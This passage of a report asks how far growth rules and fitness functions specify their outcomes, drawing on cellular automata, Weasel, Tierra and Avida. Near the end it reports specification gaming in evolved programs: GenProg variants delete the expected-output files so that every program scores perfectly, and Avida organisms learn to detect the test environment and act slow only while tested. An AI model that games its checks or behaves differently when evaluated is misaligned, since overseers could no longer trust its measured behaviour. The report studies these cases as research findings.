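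In two dimensions, the proof that a robust rule contains a recogniser still works, because it doesn't rely on the cells being in a line. Going from a recogniser to a rule is much harder. In *Self-stabilisation of Cellular Automata on Tilings*, Fatès, Taati and Marcovici (2022) study an easier problem than full robustness. They start with a correct infinite grid, damage a finite region and look for a rule that restores a correct grid and then leaves it unchanged. One of their examples requires neighbouring cells to have different colours. They found rules for two colours, for four, and for five or more, but none for three, even though a cell can check the three-colour pattern by looking only at its neighbours. With three colours, a grid with a single pair of clashing neighbours may need changes arbitrarily far away to become correct. They also show that, for some other local constraints, repairing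 large damaged regions must take extremely long unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

In *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, Casadei (2026) describes the compiler as a prelude to aggregate computing, in which a programmer writes one program for a whole collection of devices and each device works out its own part. Casadei considers this approach quite effective for self-organising patterns in space and time but hardly applicable to collections of agents that differ from one another.

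### How much the rule has to hold

A rule can grow a pattern without ever coming to rest in it, and the theorem does not apply to such a rule. A second argument still applies, because it concerns the amount of information in the pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed reference computer print x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

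*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a brief guide to the field, lists the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), which holds up to a constant. Whatever a computation f produces from x, its shortest description is no longer than those of x and the computation together. Growth is a computation too, so

K(pattern) ≤ K(rule) + K(seed) + K(running time) + K(outside inputs) + c.

This holds because a program that contains the shortest descriptions of the rule, the seed, the running time and the outside inputs can simulate the growth and print the result. The constant c is the length of the simulator, which is the same for every pattern.

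Some of these terms are small for the automata in the last section. Seven bits are enough to write any running time up to 96. The seed is usually one standard cell in the centre of the grid. The label that selects which of ten digits Sakour's automaton grows carries less than four bits, so nearly all the information about the shape of a seven has to be in the rule.

Random draws are a larger input. An automaton on a 72 × 72 grid uses one coin toss per cell per step, or about 415,000 tosses in 80 steps. If we had to count them all, we could learn almost nothing about the rule from the bound. An experiment in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* removes this difficulty. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) trained ten automata with random updates and a pool, five to grow a flower and five to grow a heart, then ran them with every cell updating at every step. All ten still had their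 picture after 4,096 steps. "Update every cell" takes only a few bits to state, so the information about the flower or the heart had to be in the rule.

Random draws can make a result longer to describe, but they can hardly ever bring it closer to a chosen target. If you fill a 40 × 40 grid with black and white by tossing coins, the result will probably have no short description, and the chance that it matches a picture chosen beforehand is 1 in 2^1600. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* recounts Leonid Levin's general theorem that no deterministic procedure can increase the information one object carries about another by more than a constant. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) adds that a procedure using randomness has only a negligible probability of increasing it substantially. Anyone who says that information arises during development must therefore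 either point to an outside input or be using "information" in a different sense.

The same reasoning applies to training, which computes the rule from the stored image, the training program and some random numbers. If nobody adjusted the program to suit the lizard, the rule's information about the lizard can only have come from the image.

The rule is large enough to hold the whole picture it grows, so comparing file sizes can't show whether it does. An image of 40 × 40 pixels with four channels contains 6,400 values, or 6,400 bytes at 8 bits each. The rule has about 8,000 parameters, which take 32,000 bytes at 32 bits each, five times as much as the image. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* describes an online demonstration that stores every parameter in 8 bits, and most of the automata still worked without severe faults. Even at that precision, the rule takes about 8,000 bytes, more than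 the image.

However, raw size can overstate complexity. An image of a plain green square also takes 6,400 bytes, though a short sentence describes it completely. Emoji compress well because they have large areas of flat colour. The rule's size can also overstate its complexity, because training starts from random numbers and many different settings can grow the same picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspect that they could make the network smaller still. No program can calculate K for every object, and compressing a file gives only an upper limit on K. We therefore cannot determine from the file sizes whether the rule is more complex than the picture. The sizes do rule out one objection to the relocation view, that the rule is too small to contain the picture.

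### How far trained automata fit the theorem

A robust rule must produce its target from every start, which no local rule can do for an emoji on a wide blank background. The same argument ruled out radius 1 for the pattern 1000. A rule that leaves the finished picture unchanged must also leave every blank neighbourhood in its background unchanged. A completely empty grid contains only blank neighbourhoods, so the rule leaves it unchanged too, and the emoji never appears. The rule would also leave unchanged a lizard moved three cells to the left, or two lizards well apart. The rule can contain a test for lizards, but the seed has to determine how many there are and where they stand.

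Zuo and colleagues point out that an automaton can never leave the empty grid, and in practice some do get stuck there. They trained ten automata with every cell updating at every step, and only three could produce their picture at step 96. Six of the seven failures ended as an empty grid. Four further attempts at two of the failed set-ups, with smaller training adjustments, all succeeded, so the failures came from that combination of settings, not from updating all the cells together.

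The theorem also requires the system to come to rest. Zuo and colleagues compared thirty automata, of which ten were trained only from the seed, ten with a pool and ten with damage. All thirty could produce their picture at step 96. By step 4,096, eight of the ten trained only from the seed had lost it, while the other 22 still had it. An automaton can thus grow a picture without coming to rest at it. The information bound still applies to these eight, because it concerns only what the grid looks like at a stated time, but the theorem's proof gives no reason to expect their rules to contain a recogniser for the picture.

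Even the stable automata may keep changing slightly. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three automata to grow the lizard, using a pool, damage and no random updates. One had visibly formed the picture by step 60, but its cells' internal numbers were still drifting hundreds of steps later. After thousands of steps, all three were oscillating by amounts far too small to see. Large wounds could also push an automaton into a second, separate mode of behaviour.

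Loosening the theorem to mark every neighbourhood in which the rule changes almost nothing could break its proof, which requires a line that starts in an accepted arrangement to stay there forever. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of states, while the cells' states are continuous numbers. Casadei warns that theorems about local rules tend to fail when their assumptions are relaxed, so for trained automata this one is a guide to what to look for, not a guarantee.

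The recogniser is hard to find in a trained rule. A rule with two states and radius 2 has only 32 neighbourhoods in the middle of the line, and a person could go through them in a few minutes. But in a neural cellular automaton, a 3 × 3 block contains 144 numbers. Even at 8 bits each, they have about 10^347 possible combinations, so nobody can list the ones that the rule leaves unchanged. Running the automaton and looking at what grows is far easier. This supports the concealment view, since the rule can contain the information about the picture in a form that no one can read directly.

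### What a recogniser shows about the designer

A recogniser also doesn't show everything the designer would have allowed. Suppose the pattern is "all ones or all zeros". The rule "always take state 1" is a robust solution, but its recogniser accepts only the line of ones. Someone who studied the rule could not discover that zeros were equally acceptable. Yamins and Nagpal allow for this by requiring a recogniser to accept at least one arrangement of each possible length, but not necessarily every arrangement in the pattern.

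A rule's recogniser cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. If a designer wanted repetitions of 100 but typed 1000 into the compiler, the resulting rule would form repetitions of 1000 from every start and repair any damage to them, and its recogniser would accept the result every time. Like an embryo's genome, the recogniser determines where growth stops, whether or not that is the right place. To find the error, someone would have to compare the finished line with what the designer wanted.

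## What does a fitness function specify?

Engineers who cannot work out a design by hand can let a computer evolve one, and they specify what they want in the fitness function. The most argued-over example is Weasel, a program Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker*. It starts with 28 random characters and evolves them into a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The program contains the whole line, so its fitness function has a target as exact as the lizard image.

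### A stored sentence

Elsberry (2008) describes the procedure in *Dembski and Marks Are Still Mischaracterizing Dawkins' "Weasel"*. The program starts with a population of random strings and finds the one that matches the stored line in the most positions. It makes the next population by copying that string, with a small chance of an error at each character, and repeats this until a string matches completely. According to *Weasel Ware*, a web page of simulations by two of the program's critics, the run that Dawkins printed took 64 generations.

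Each position can hold any of 27 characters, the 26 letters and a space, so the number of possible strings is

27^28 ≈ 1.2 × 10^40.

This is 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits, so a single blind guess is about as likely to match the line as someone is to call 133 coin tosses in a row correctly.

Weasel is much faster than guessing because it keeps partial successes. Suppose that a string has only one wrong letter, that each generation consists of 100 copies, and that every character has a 5% chance of changing into one of the other 26. A copy corrects the last letter without spoiling any of the rest with probability

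0.05 × (1/26) × 0.95^27 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. With 100 copies per generation, the finished line appears after about 20 generations on average. About 24 of every 100 copies have no errors at all, so the best copy is almost never worse than its parent.

### The charge that the programmer supplied the answer

The philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks defend intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a way to measure how much help a search receives. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the assisted search with probability q, the active information is

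I₊ = −log₂(p/q) = log₂(q/p).

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Someone who tries eight of the 100,000 combinations succeeds with probability 0.00008, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If they know that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits, or one bit per wheel, because the hint halves each wheel's options. A false hint can make the active information negative, because someone who tries only odd digits on this lock will never open it. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, correctly points out that these quantities are logarithms of probabilities under a new name, but that doesn't make them useless.

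Weasel almost always succeeds, so q is close to 1, and its active information, measured against a single guess, is the full 133 bits. Dembski and Marks credit such information to the programmer. They are right about Weasel, since storing a different line makes that line evolve instead. Dawkins would not have disputed this. *War of the Weasels* (Thomas, 2010) notes that Dawkins explicitly said that real evolution has no distant target, and that he meant the program only to show the power of cumulative selection.

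*Weasel Ware* also compares several ways of answering a guess, all based on the same stored line. If the program answers only "right" or "wrong", a string with 27 correct letters gets the same answer as a string with none, and evolution does no better than blind guessing. If it marks every correct letter, evolution is unnecessary, because a person can ask where the As are, then the Bs, and have the whole line after at most 27 questions. Weasel's score, the number of matching letters, is more informative than the first kind of answer and less informative than the second. A fitness function therefore determines which outcomes are best and also ranks all the others, and this ranking guides the search towards the best ones.

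*The program is still there* (2026) gives a limit on how much advance knowledge can replace searching. For methods that learn only from a candidate's score, each bit of structure built into the search saves at most one bit of the remaining search. So far the proof covers only all-or-nothing scores. The lock reaches this limit exactly, since 5 bits of knowledge cut the number of combinations by a factor of 2^5, or 32.

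Dembski and Marks also wrongly described Weasel as locking each letter in place once it was correct. Every letter can change in every copy, and *Weasel Ware* now concedes the mistake. Elsberry ran Weasel and a locking version 100 times at each of several mutation rates. Weasel examined only two to three times as many strings as the locking version at low rates, and slightly over ten times as many at high rates. The mistake doesn't affect the charge that the programmer supplied the stored line, since both versions score strings against it. But it does change the explanation of how correct letters accumulate, because locking would need a mechanism to detect and protect them, whereas Weasel only compares whole strings and copies the best one.

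### A score with more winners than its author counted

Eric Holloway, another critic, wrote a Weasel with two target lines, the original and "IT LOOKS LIKE A WEASEL TO ME", which also has 28 characters. His score counted the positions at which a string matched either line. The program almost never produced either line, but instead produced mixtures of the two, which might begin "IETHOOKS". Holloway concluded that natural selection fails when it has more than one target.

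*Methinks it is sort-of like two weasels*, a blog post, shows what went wrong. The two lines agree at three positions and differ at the other 25. At each of those 25 a string can match either line and still get full marks, so the number of perfect strings is

2^25 = 33,554,432.

Holloway had two sentences in mind, but he wrote a score with more than 33 million equally good answers, and the program reliably found one of them. To favour the two sentences, he could have compared each string with each whole sentence and kept the better score.

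Measuring active information leads to the same conclusion. Hitting one of the perfect strings by blind guessing has a difficulty of about 108 bits, and the program always succeeds, so the score contributes 108 bits. If only the two sentences count as success, the blind difficulty rises to 132 bits, but the program reaches one of them with a chance of only 2 in 2^25, which is a difficulty of 24 bits. The difference is again 108 bits. Holloway's hopes change what counts as success without changing how much the score narrows down the outcome.

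### Shortest networks

Thomas, a physicist and mathematician, wanted an evolutionary program with no stored answer. He chose Steiner's problem, which is to connect a set of points by the shortest network of straight lines, with extra junctions allowed. In a square with sides of length 1, three sides connect the four corners with a total length of 3, and the two diagonals connect them with a total length of about 2.83. The shortest network has two junctions inside the square, joined by a short line, and each junction is also connected to its two nearest corners. It looks like a bow tie and has a total length of 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

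In Thomas's program, each candidate is a string of letters and numbers that encodes the number and positions of any extra junctions and which points to connect. The score is the total length of the lines. The program assigns a length of 100,000 to any network that leaves out a given point, so that network almost certainly loses. The program compares networks only with one another, not with a solution. Most runs ended in a network slightly longer than the best one, often by less than 1%.

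Thomas then set up six points in a grid, expecting the best network to be two bow ties side by side with a total length of 1,839 units. He ran the program 300 times overnight and found much shorter networks. In the best one, both bow ties were twisted and a bent line of three segments joined them in the middle. The program also found its mirror image. Chance alone doesn't explain this success, because random guessing, at 8,000 networks per second for dozens of hours, never matched what evolution produced every 90 seconds.

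Defenders of intelligent design replied that "shorter is better" was itself the target, because a Steiner network is by definition the shortest. Thomas answered that the instruction to build a vehicle that carries people to the Moon and back does not contain the plans of the Apollo spacecraft.

Both sides are partly right. The six points and the rule about length determine which networks are best. A short program could in principle try every network on Thomas's grid and print the shortest, so by the inequality from the last section, the solution contains hardly any information beyond the points, the rule and that program. In this sense, evolution added nothing. But Thomas wrote the rule and still expected the wrong network. A person can completely specify an outcome with a criterion without knowing what the outcome is, which is impossible with a stored target they have looked at. Engineers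 use criteria for this reason, and it is also why the results surprise them.

### Where the help comes from

*The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) asks "whence the assistance" that a successful search requires. The question is sound, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does well on one problem must therefore suit that problem. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) shows that at most a fraction 2^−b of all possible search strategies gain b bits or more over blind search, so fewer than one in a thousand gain 10 bits.

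Much of the information in Thomas's program came from Thomas, who chose length as the score, set the penalty for missing a point and decided how strings would encode networks. But active information doesn't measure only what a programmer specified. Dembski and Marks themselves calculate that 1,024 blind guesses produce about 10 bits of it compared with a single guess. Those bits come only from guessing more often, since nobody has specified anything about the target.

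Dembski (2009), in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, presented the work on active information as support for intelligent design. The argument about living things needs a further step, for which Dembski and Marks had a second-level theorem. By this theorem, the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the active information the search has to provide. The argument is that if good searches are so rare, someone seems to have picked the one that produced living things.

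Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, explain why this does not follow. They examine a later version of the argument, by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks, in which a "search" is any process that ends at each possible genotype with some probability. The collection of possible searches therefore includes processes that ignore fitness and processes that move towards the least fit organisms. Any process in which fitter variants replace less fit ones is already rare in such a collection, without anyone having to select it.

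Their example is a stretch of DNA with 1,000 bases, which has 4^1000 possible sequences, so specifying one takes 2,000 bits. A simple climber starts at a random sequence, looks at the 3,000 sequences that differ from it by one base, and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. The target is the single fittest sequence. A climber that can't move reaches it only by starting there, but one move lets the climber also reach it from any of the target's 3,000 neighbours, which makes success 3,001 times as likely. This gain is 11.6 bits of active information, and it comes solely from the fact that sequences differ in fitness.

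How much extra moves help depends on how smoothly fitness changes from one sequence to the next. In the smoothest case, 49 moves are enough from about 1.2 × 10^107 starting points, which amounts to about 356 bits. At the other extreme, English simulated completely random fitness values, so a sequence's fitness could not be predicted from its neighbours'. The climber still typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all others. Real organisms are much closer to the smooth case, because in ordinary physics distant things interact weakly and changing one base is usually less disruptive than changing all of them. Evolution also does not have to find the fittest sequence, since a species can flourish without it.

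Felsenstein and English add that someone may still ask who set up the laws of physics, but they leave that question to cosmologists. The same caution applies to the relocation view, because active information shows only that something made an outcome more likely than blind chance would. It doesn't identify the cause or show that anyone intended the outcome, so a defender of relocation still has to name a condition and change it.

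### Evolving a flag

Researchers have evolved growing systems with targets as well as with criteria. Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024), in *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials*, evolved neural cellular automata that form a Czech flag on a grid of 8 × 8 cells in 25 steps. Their fitness function compares every cell with a stored flag:

r = (2n_correct − 64) + 0.25 n_held − 0.5 n_stuck.

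Here n_correct is the number of cells with the right colour at the end, n_held is the number of steps at which the whole flag was right, and n_stuck is the number of steps at which the cells were stuck in a wrong pattern. The cells never receive the resulting score. A flag with four wrong cells gets 2 × 60 − 64 = 56 from the first term. A flag that is right at the end gets 64, and one that was right throughout gets 70.25.

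An automaton's genome contains the starting state of all 64 cells, four numbers for each, and the network that the cells share. The flag can therefore be stored in the starting state, in the network or partly in both. To compare these options, the researchers ran evolution once with the cells' actions switched off, so that the genome had to contain the flag directly, and once with the cells active. Random noise disturbed the cells at every step. In a typical pair of runs, evolution needed 668 generations with inactive cells and 428 with active ones.

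The larger experiment, with 15 runs for every combination of settings, gives a more mixed result. With little or no noise, the direct method was faster, unsurprisingly, since nothing disturbed a completed flag. When the noise was at least 0.375 times the largest change a cell could make in one step, the direct method found no solution within 2,000 generations. Active cells did find solutions, because they could correct errors as they arose. At these noise levels, they did best when they carried out only half the changes their network proposed. The researchers suspect that early in evolution, when the networks are still random, constant activity destroys even good starting states.

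All these runs used the same score, so the score did not determine where the genome would store the flag, though it could still influence this. In the run with active cells, the starting state slowly came to resemble the flag. Hartl and colleagues attribute this to the small reward for holding the flag, which cells earn from the first step if they start with the flag already complete.

They then changed the objective by replacing the stored Czech flag with another flag, and continued evolving automata that could already form the Czech one. The new flags were three plain ones (blue, white and red), a Viennese flag, and two that combined blue with white or with red. Automata with highly active cells adapted in as few as 10 generations, or 20 for the three harder flags, while evolving the Czech flag from scratch took well over 100. Some of this difference may be because the new flags are simpler,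 since the comparison is not with evolving those same flags from scratch.

The cells produced a different flag only after the researchers stored it in the fitness function and selected for it, as the relocation view predicts. The earlier evolution made a new specification easier to meet, but the researchers still had to supply one. By contrast, one automaton that had evolved without noise held its flag perfectly for at least 25 steps at a noise level of 0.25, with no further evolution. In that test, the conditions became harder but the standard of success stayed the same.

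### Robots selected for movement, then for regrowth

Horibe, Walker and Risi (2021), in *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata*, started with a criterion rather than a drawn body. Their automata grow simulated robots from one cell, using small cubes of four materials. Two are muscles that expand and contract in opposite rhythm, and the other two are passive, one stiff and one soft. In the first experiments, on flat robots, fitness was how far the robot's centre of mass moved in a quarter of a second. Evolution produced hooks, zigzags, S-shapes and two-legged robots that pushed themselves along like frogs.

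In three dimensions, the same criterion produced nothing but boxes in preliminary runs. Horibe and colleagues had no particular body in mind, but they did want variety, so they added a charge for material:

fitness = distance − cost of the cubes used.

The robots now included jumpers, rollers and a crawler with several short legs. The new term penalized solid boxes but did not describe any of these bodies. The simulated physics allowed many other ways to move.

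The researchers then cut one side off three of the best robots. The original automata could not regrow the missing parts, as one would expect if selection had scored only how far undamaged robots travelled. The researchers therefore evolved a second automaton for each robot, solely to repair it. Its fitness was the number of positions, out of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, at which the regrown body matched the original. This measure used the original body as a stored target, although no one had specified that body when the robot first evolved.

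The second automata matched the original two-legged robot at 718 positions, the three-legged one at 728 and the many-legged one at 667. Empty positions also count as matches, so a robot that has lost a thin leg starts with a score close to the maximum. The robots recovered their movement much less well. The three-legged robot had only one wrong cube but regained less than half of its original distance, apparently because it needed that cube to keep from spinning. The many-legged robot travelled 12% of its original distance after the damage and 22% after regrowth.

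The repair score treated all 729 positions alike, though one mattered far more for movement than most. Scoring distance travelled, as Sudhakaran and colleagues suggested for flying machines, might have restored movement without restoring the old body. Horibe and colleagues would therefore have had to decide which of the two they wanted.

### Meeting the score without meeting the intention

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, which covered ground quickly and required no legs. Some turned a somersault to travel further. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began.

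Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became tall towers that stood still. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. A tower that stood still would score nothing on this measure, but some creatures evolved a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Jumping scores improved nearly tenfold, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched the creatures move.

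In both cases the outcome followed the written score closely, and it changed when the researcher changed the formula. This is relocation in its strict form, but the formula did not quite capture what its author wanted. Krcah had written it himself, and it fits into one sentence. He still could not foresee which bodies would score highest on it, so someone can read a specification without knowing its consequences.

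These stories do not show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions. They do report that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

Storing the correct output does not prevent this. The same collection describes experiments with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had saved in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores but were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave every program a perfect score. The researchers had specified the correct output exactly, but selection depended on the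 score that the code returned.

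## Is anything specified when no fitness function is written?

In every example of artificial evolution so far in this report, a program scored each candidate and copied the candidates accordingly. Researchers call this explicit fitness. Biologists usually work with implicit fitness, the number of offspring an organism leaves, which nobody has to specify beforehand. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system of self-copying computer programs with only implicit fitness.

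### One cycle in Tierra

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a block of memory, the "soup", with room for about 60,000 instructions. A run starts with one 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, obtains a free block of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own simulated processor, and the parent starts on another copy. The first copy takes 839 steps.

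The real computer serves the simulated processors in turn, giving each program a short slice of time. The system introduces errors by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and, at a lower rate, random bits throughout the soup. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, so that one meant to add 1 adds 0 or 2.

After about 400,000 steps, the soup holds some 375 programs and is 80% full. A routine called the reaper then starts removing programs from the front of a queue. Newborn programs join at the back, so the oldest generally go first, but a program moves forward when one of its instructions fails and backward when it successfully executes one of two difficult instructions. New copies take over the freed memory, and the cycle continues without any part of the system rating the programs.

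### Parasites

Tierra's programs find places in memory by searching for patterns. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program, so flipping one bit turns the start mark into an end mark. A program with this mutation reaches the false end mark first, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and produces an offspring of that length with no copying routine.

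That offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code and only prevents them from overwriting one another. When the short program calls for a copying routine, the search extends into the surrounding memory until it finds a neighbour's routine, which the program then runs. Ray calls such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million steps.

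Later, 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted the parasites, and then 51-instruction parasites evolved that got round the resistance. Hyper-parasites also evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on, which drove the parasites extinct. Then 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, as did 27-instruction cheats that sat between them and captured their processors. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

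In most evolutionary simulations, the organisms are data, which the simulator selects and copies by criteria its author chose. Ray thought such selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms are not "free to invent their own fitness functions", and argued for building a system in which they were. This slightly understates what selection by a written score can produce. Krcah's creatures won a jumping contest by somersaulting, which Krcah had not foreseen. But the rule for winning stayed the same throughout the run. In Tierra, a program at first does well by copying itself in few steps. Once parasites are common, resistance to them also helps, and once resistance is common, so does a way round it. The programs don't invent these criteria in the ordinary sense. The criteria change because each program's chances depend on its neighbours, which keep evolving.

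Ray tested how much the neighbours matter. With mutation switched off, a community of non-parasitic programs went from twenty sizes to eight after 30 million steps. When Ray restarted the same community with one parasite added, sixteen sizes were left, including the parasite. Ray made only one comparison, but the operating system's rules were the same in both runs.

### What Ray had already decided

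Ray still specified a great deal. He designed the language's 32 instructions so that a program would often still work after a random change, which is hardly ever true of ordinary machine code. He also wrote the ancestor, made memory scarce, and set the mutation rate and the reaper's rules.

The mutation rate alone makes a large difference. When mutations hit every program, or every second one, in each generation, the community often died out. Programs shrank fastest when one in four mutated, and their sizes varied most when one in eight or one in sixteen did.

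The clearest demonstration comes from the rule for sharing processor time. Ray could make the slice that a program receives depend on its length s:

slice = c × s^p,

where c is a constant and p is a number that Ray called the slicer power. At p = 0 every program gets the same slice. At p = 1 a program twice as long gets twice the time, which Ray counts as neutral towards size, and above 1 long programs get more time per instruction than short ones.

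In Ray's experiments, the 80-instruction ancestor takes 839 steps to make its first copy, and a 22-instruction descendant takes 146. Suppose both get equally many turns, and the length of a turn is proportional to program size raised to the power p. The descendant then reproduces 5.7 times as fast as the ancestor at p = 0 and 1.6 times as fast at p = 1. At p = 2, with both programs unchanged, the ancestor reproduces 2.3 times as fast as the descendant.

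The evolved populations followed the rule even though nobody scored programs for their length, which is the kind of evidence the relocation view needs. Under selection for small size, programs shrank until they reached a limit, which was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. Under selection for large size, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000.

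The neutral setting is harder to interpret. Programs stayed at eighty-odd instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within a million or two steps. The time-sharing rule does not explain the jump. These runs also let programs search much further for patterns than usual, so they differ from the others in more than the slicer power.

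In *Creativity in Evolution*, a chapter on the design of such systems, Taylor argues that Tierra's programs don't really compete for processor time, because any number of them can run in each round and only memory runs out. Memory may limit the total number of programs, but a program with a larger share of each round fills free memory sooner, so processor time also helps determine which programs occupy memory. One of Ray's evolved programs had even acquired an adaptation that doubled its share of processor time.

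### How far such a system can go

Taylor's main criticism in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), a doctoral thesis, is that the designer's choices limit what can evolve far more than the talk of freedom suggests. Taylor suggests that most of Tierra's interesting behaviour evolved because the facilities for it "were engineered into the original language specification". The parasites, for example, needed a search that continues into other programs and permission to run what it finds. It also helped that the ancestor's two marks happened to differ by only one bit.

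Taylor built a related system, Cosmos, without these features, and no parasites evolved in it, as Taylor had expected. Cosmos differs from Tierra in many other ways, so this result alone does not isolate the cause. The cause is clearer in Avida, another descendant of Tierra. Under its default settings, programs cannot read their neighbours' code, so parasites of this kind cannot arise.

Ray was still right that nobody had programmed the parasites. His design made them possible without specifying them. Taylor's point is that a designer who decides what organisms can do to one another has ruled out most outcomes before selection begins.

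The innovations that did evolve in Tierra were either ways of exploiting or resisting other programs or more efficient ways of copying. One program copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, which reduced the steps needed to copy each instruction from the ancestor's ten to six. Taylor calls such advances "more-of-the-same". Ray had hoped for more because instruction sets like Tierra's can in principle carry out any computation, which suggested that evolution could reach any level of complexity. But a program that can calculate anything is still limited in what it can do. No matter how it evolves, a Tierra program cannot write to a neighbour's memory or redesign its own processor, which lies outside the soup.

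Taylor cites a much older example from the 1950s, when Nils Barricelli built a row of cells in which whole numbers reproduced and mutated. The system met the basic requirements for evolution, but Barricelli saw that the numbers would never become anything but numbers, however many mutations occurred.

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, traces the limit to the building blocks and the laws of the environment. A physical part has many properties, so a structure that selection favoured for one of them may later be useful for another. Parts in most software have only the properties that somebody wrote for them. This limit differs from a fitness function because it excludes some outcomes without ranking the rest.

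### Rewards in Avida

In Avida, experimenters can add a written reward, but survival still depends on copying. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each run with 3,600 identical programs on a grid, one per cell. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. When a program reproduces, its offspring replaces whatever is in a randomly chosen neighbouring cell or the parent's own, so the rule for placing offspring also determines which programs die.

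Programs could speed themselves up by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Each operation multiplied a program's processor time by a fixed factor, once in its life. The factor was 2 for the two easiest operations and 32 for the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings and puts a 1 wherever they agree. A program that performed all nine multiplied its time by 2^25, or about 33 million. Its expected rate of reproduction was

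fitness = (length × rewards) / (processor steps needed for one copy),

where "rewards" is the product of the factors it had earned.

Avida's reward scheme falls between a fitness function like Weasel's and no fitness function at all. Lenski and colleagues wrote the rewards, but a program could benefit from them only by copying itself. They also wrote a 19-instruction program by hand that performs EQU but cannot reproduce. A fitness function for EQU would have given that program the highest score, but in Avida it would have left no descendants.

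EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine operations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although these populations tried more different programs on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. The reward for EQU was the same in both cases, but without rewards for simpler operations, nothing preserved the partial successes that could lead to it. No single simpler operation was essential. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the researchers removed the reward for one or two of these operations at a time.

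The reward for EQU itself also mattered, because in 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that first produced EQU damaged other abilities so much that it would have been a handicap without that reward. Which operation evolved therefore depended on what the researchers had written, but how the programs performed it did not, and the 23 solutions differed widely, relying on from 17 to 43 instructions.

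Changing the supply of resources had an even larger effect. The magazine Discover (2005) reported that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that programs process. The reward for an operation was then smaller when many programs were using it. EQU evolved in every trial, and in about a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected this was because several kinds of program could now coexist, so there were more chances for EQU to evolve.

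### A cull that favoured slow tests

Ofria also used Avida to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. According to Lehman and colleagues, this meant separating the advantage of performing rewarded operations from that of withstanding harmful mutations. Ofria tried to hold the first constant by removing every mutation that increased copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it; otherwise, the system returned it to the population.

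Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers and to copy quickly when they received any others. In the version Discover printed, the programs stopped processing numbers, which would also have made them look slow because they would have lost their rewards.

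Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, like those in the main population. This helped, but speeds still rose, because programs evolved that performed rewarded operations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. If it passed, it could still run faster half the time in the main population, and its exact copies were not tested again because only new mutations triggered the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any program in the main population that would have outpaced its ancestors.

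Ofria wanted a population that did not get faster. The first rule instead favoured programs that were fast everywhere except in the test, and the second favoured programs that were fast unpredictably. The outcome changed each time Ofria changed the rule, so the rule and its surroundings steered evolution. The constant inputs were as much part of the selection regime as the instruction to delete fast mutants, although Ofria had not chosen them for their effect on evolution. Someone who had read only the culling rule would have expected the population not to get faster.

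### Does a selection regime specify anything?

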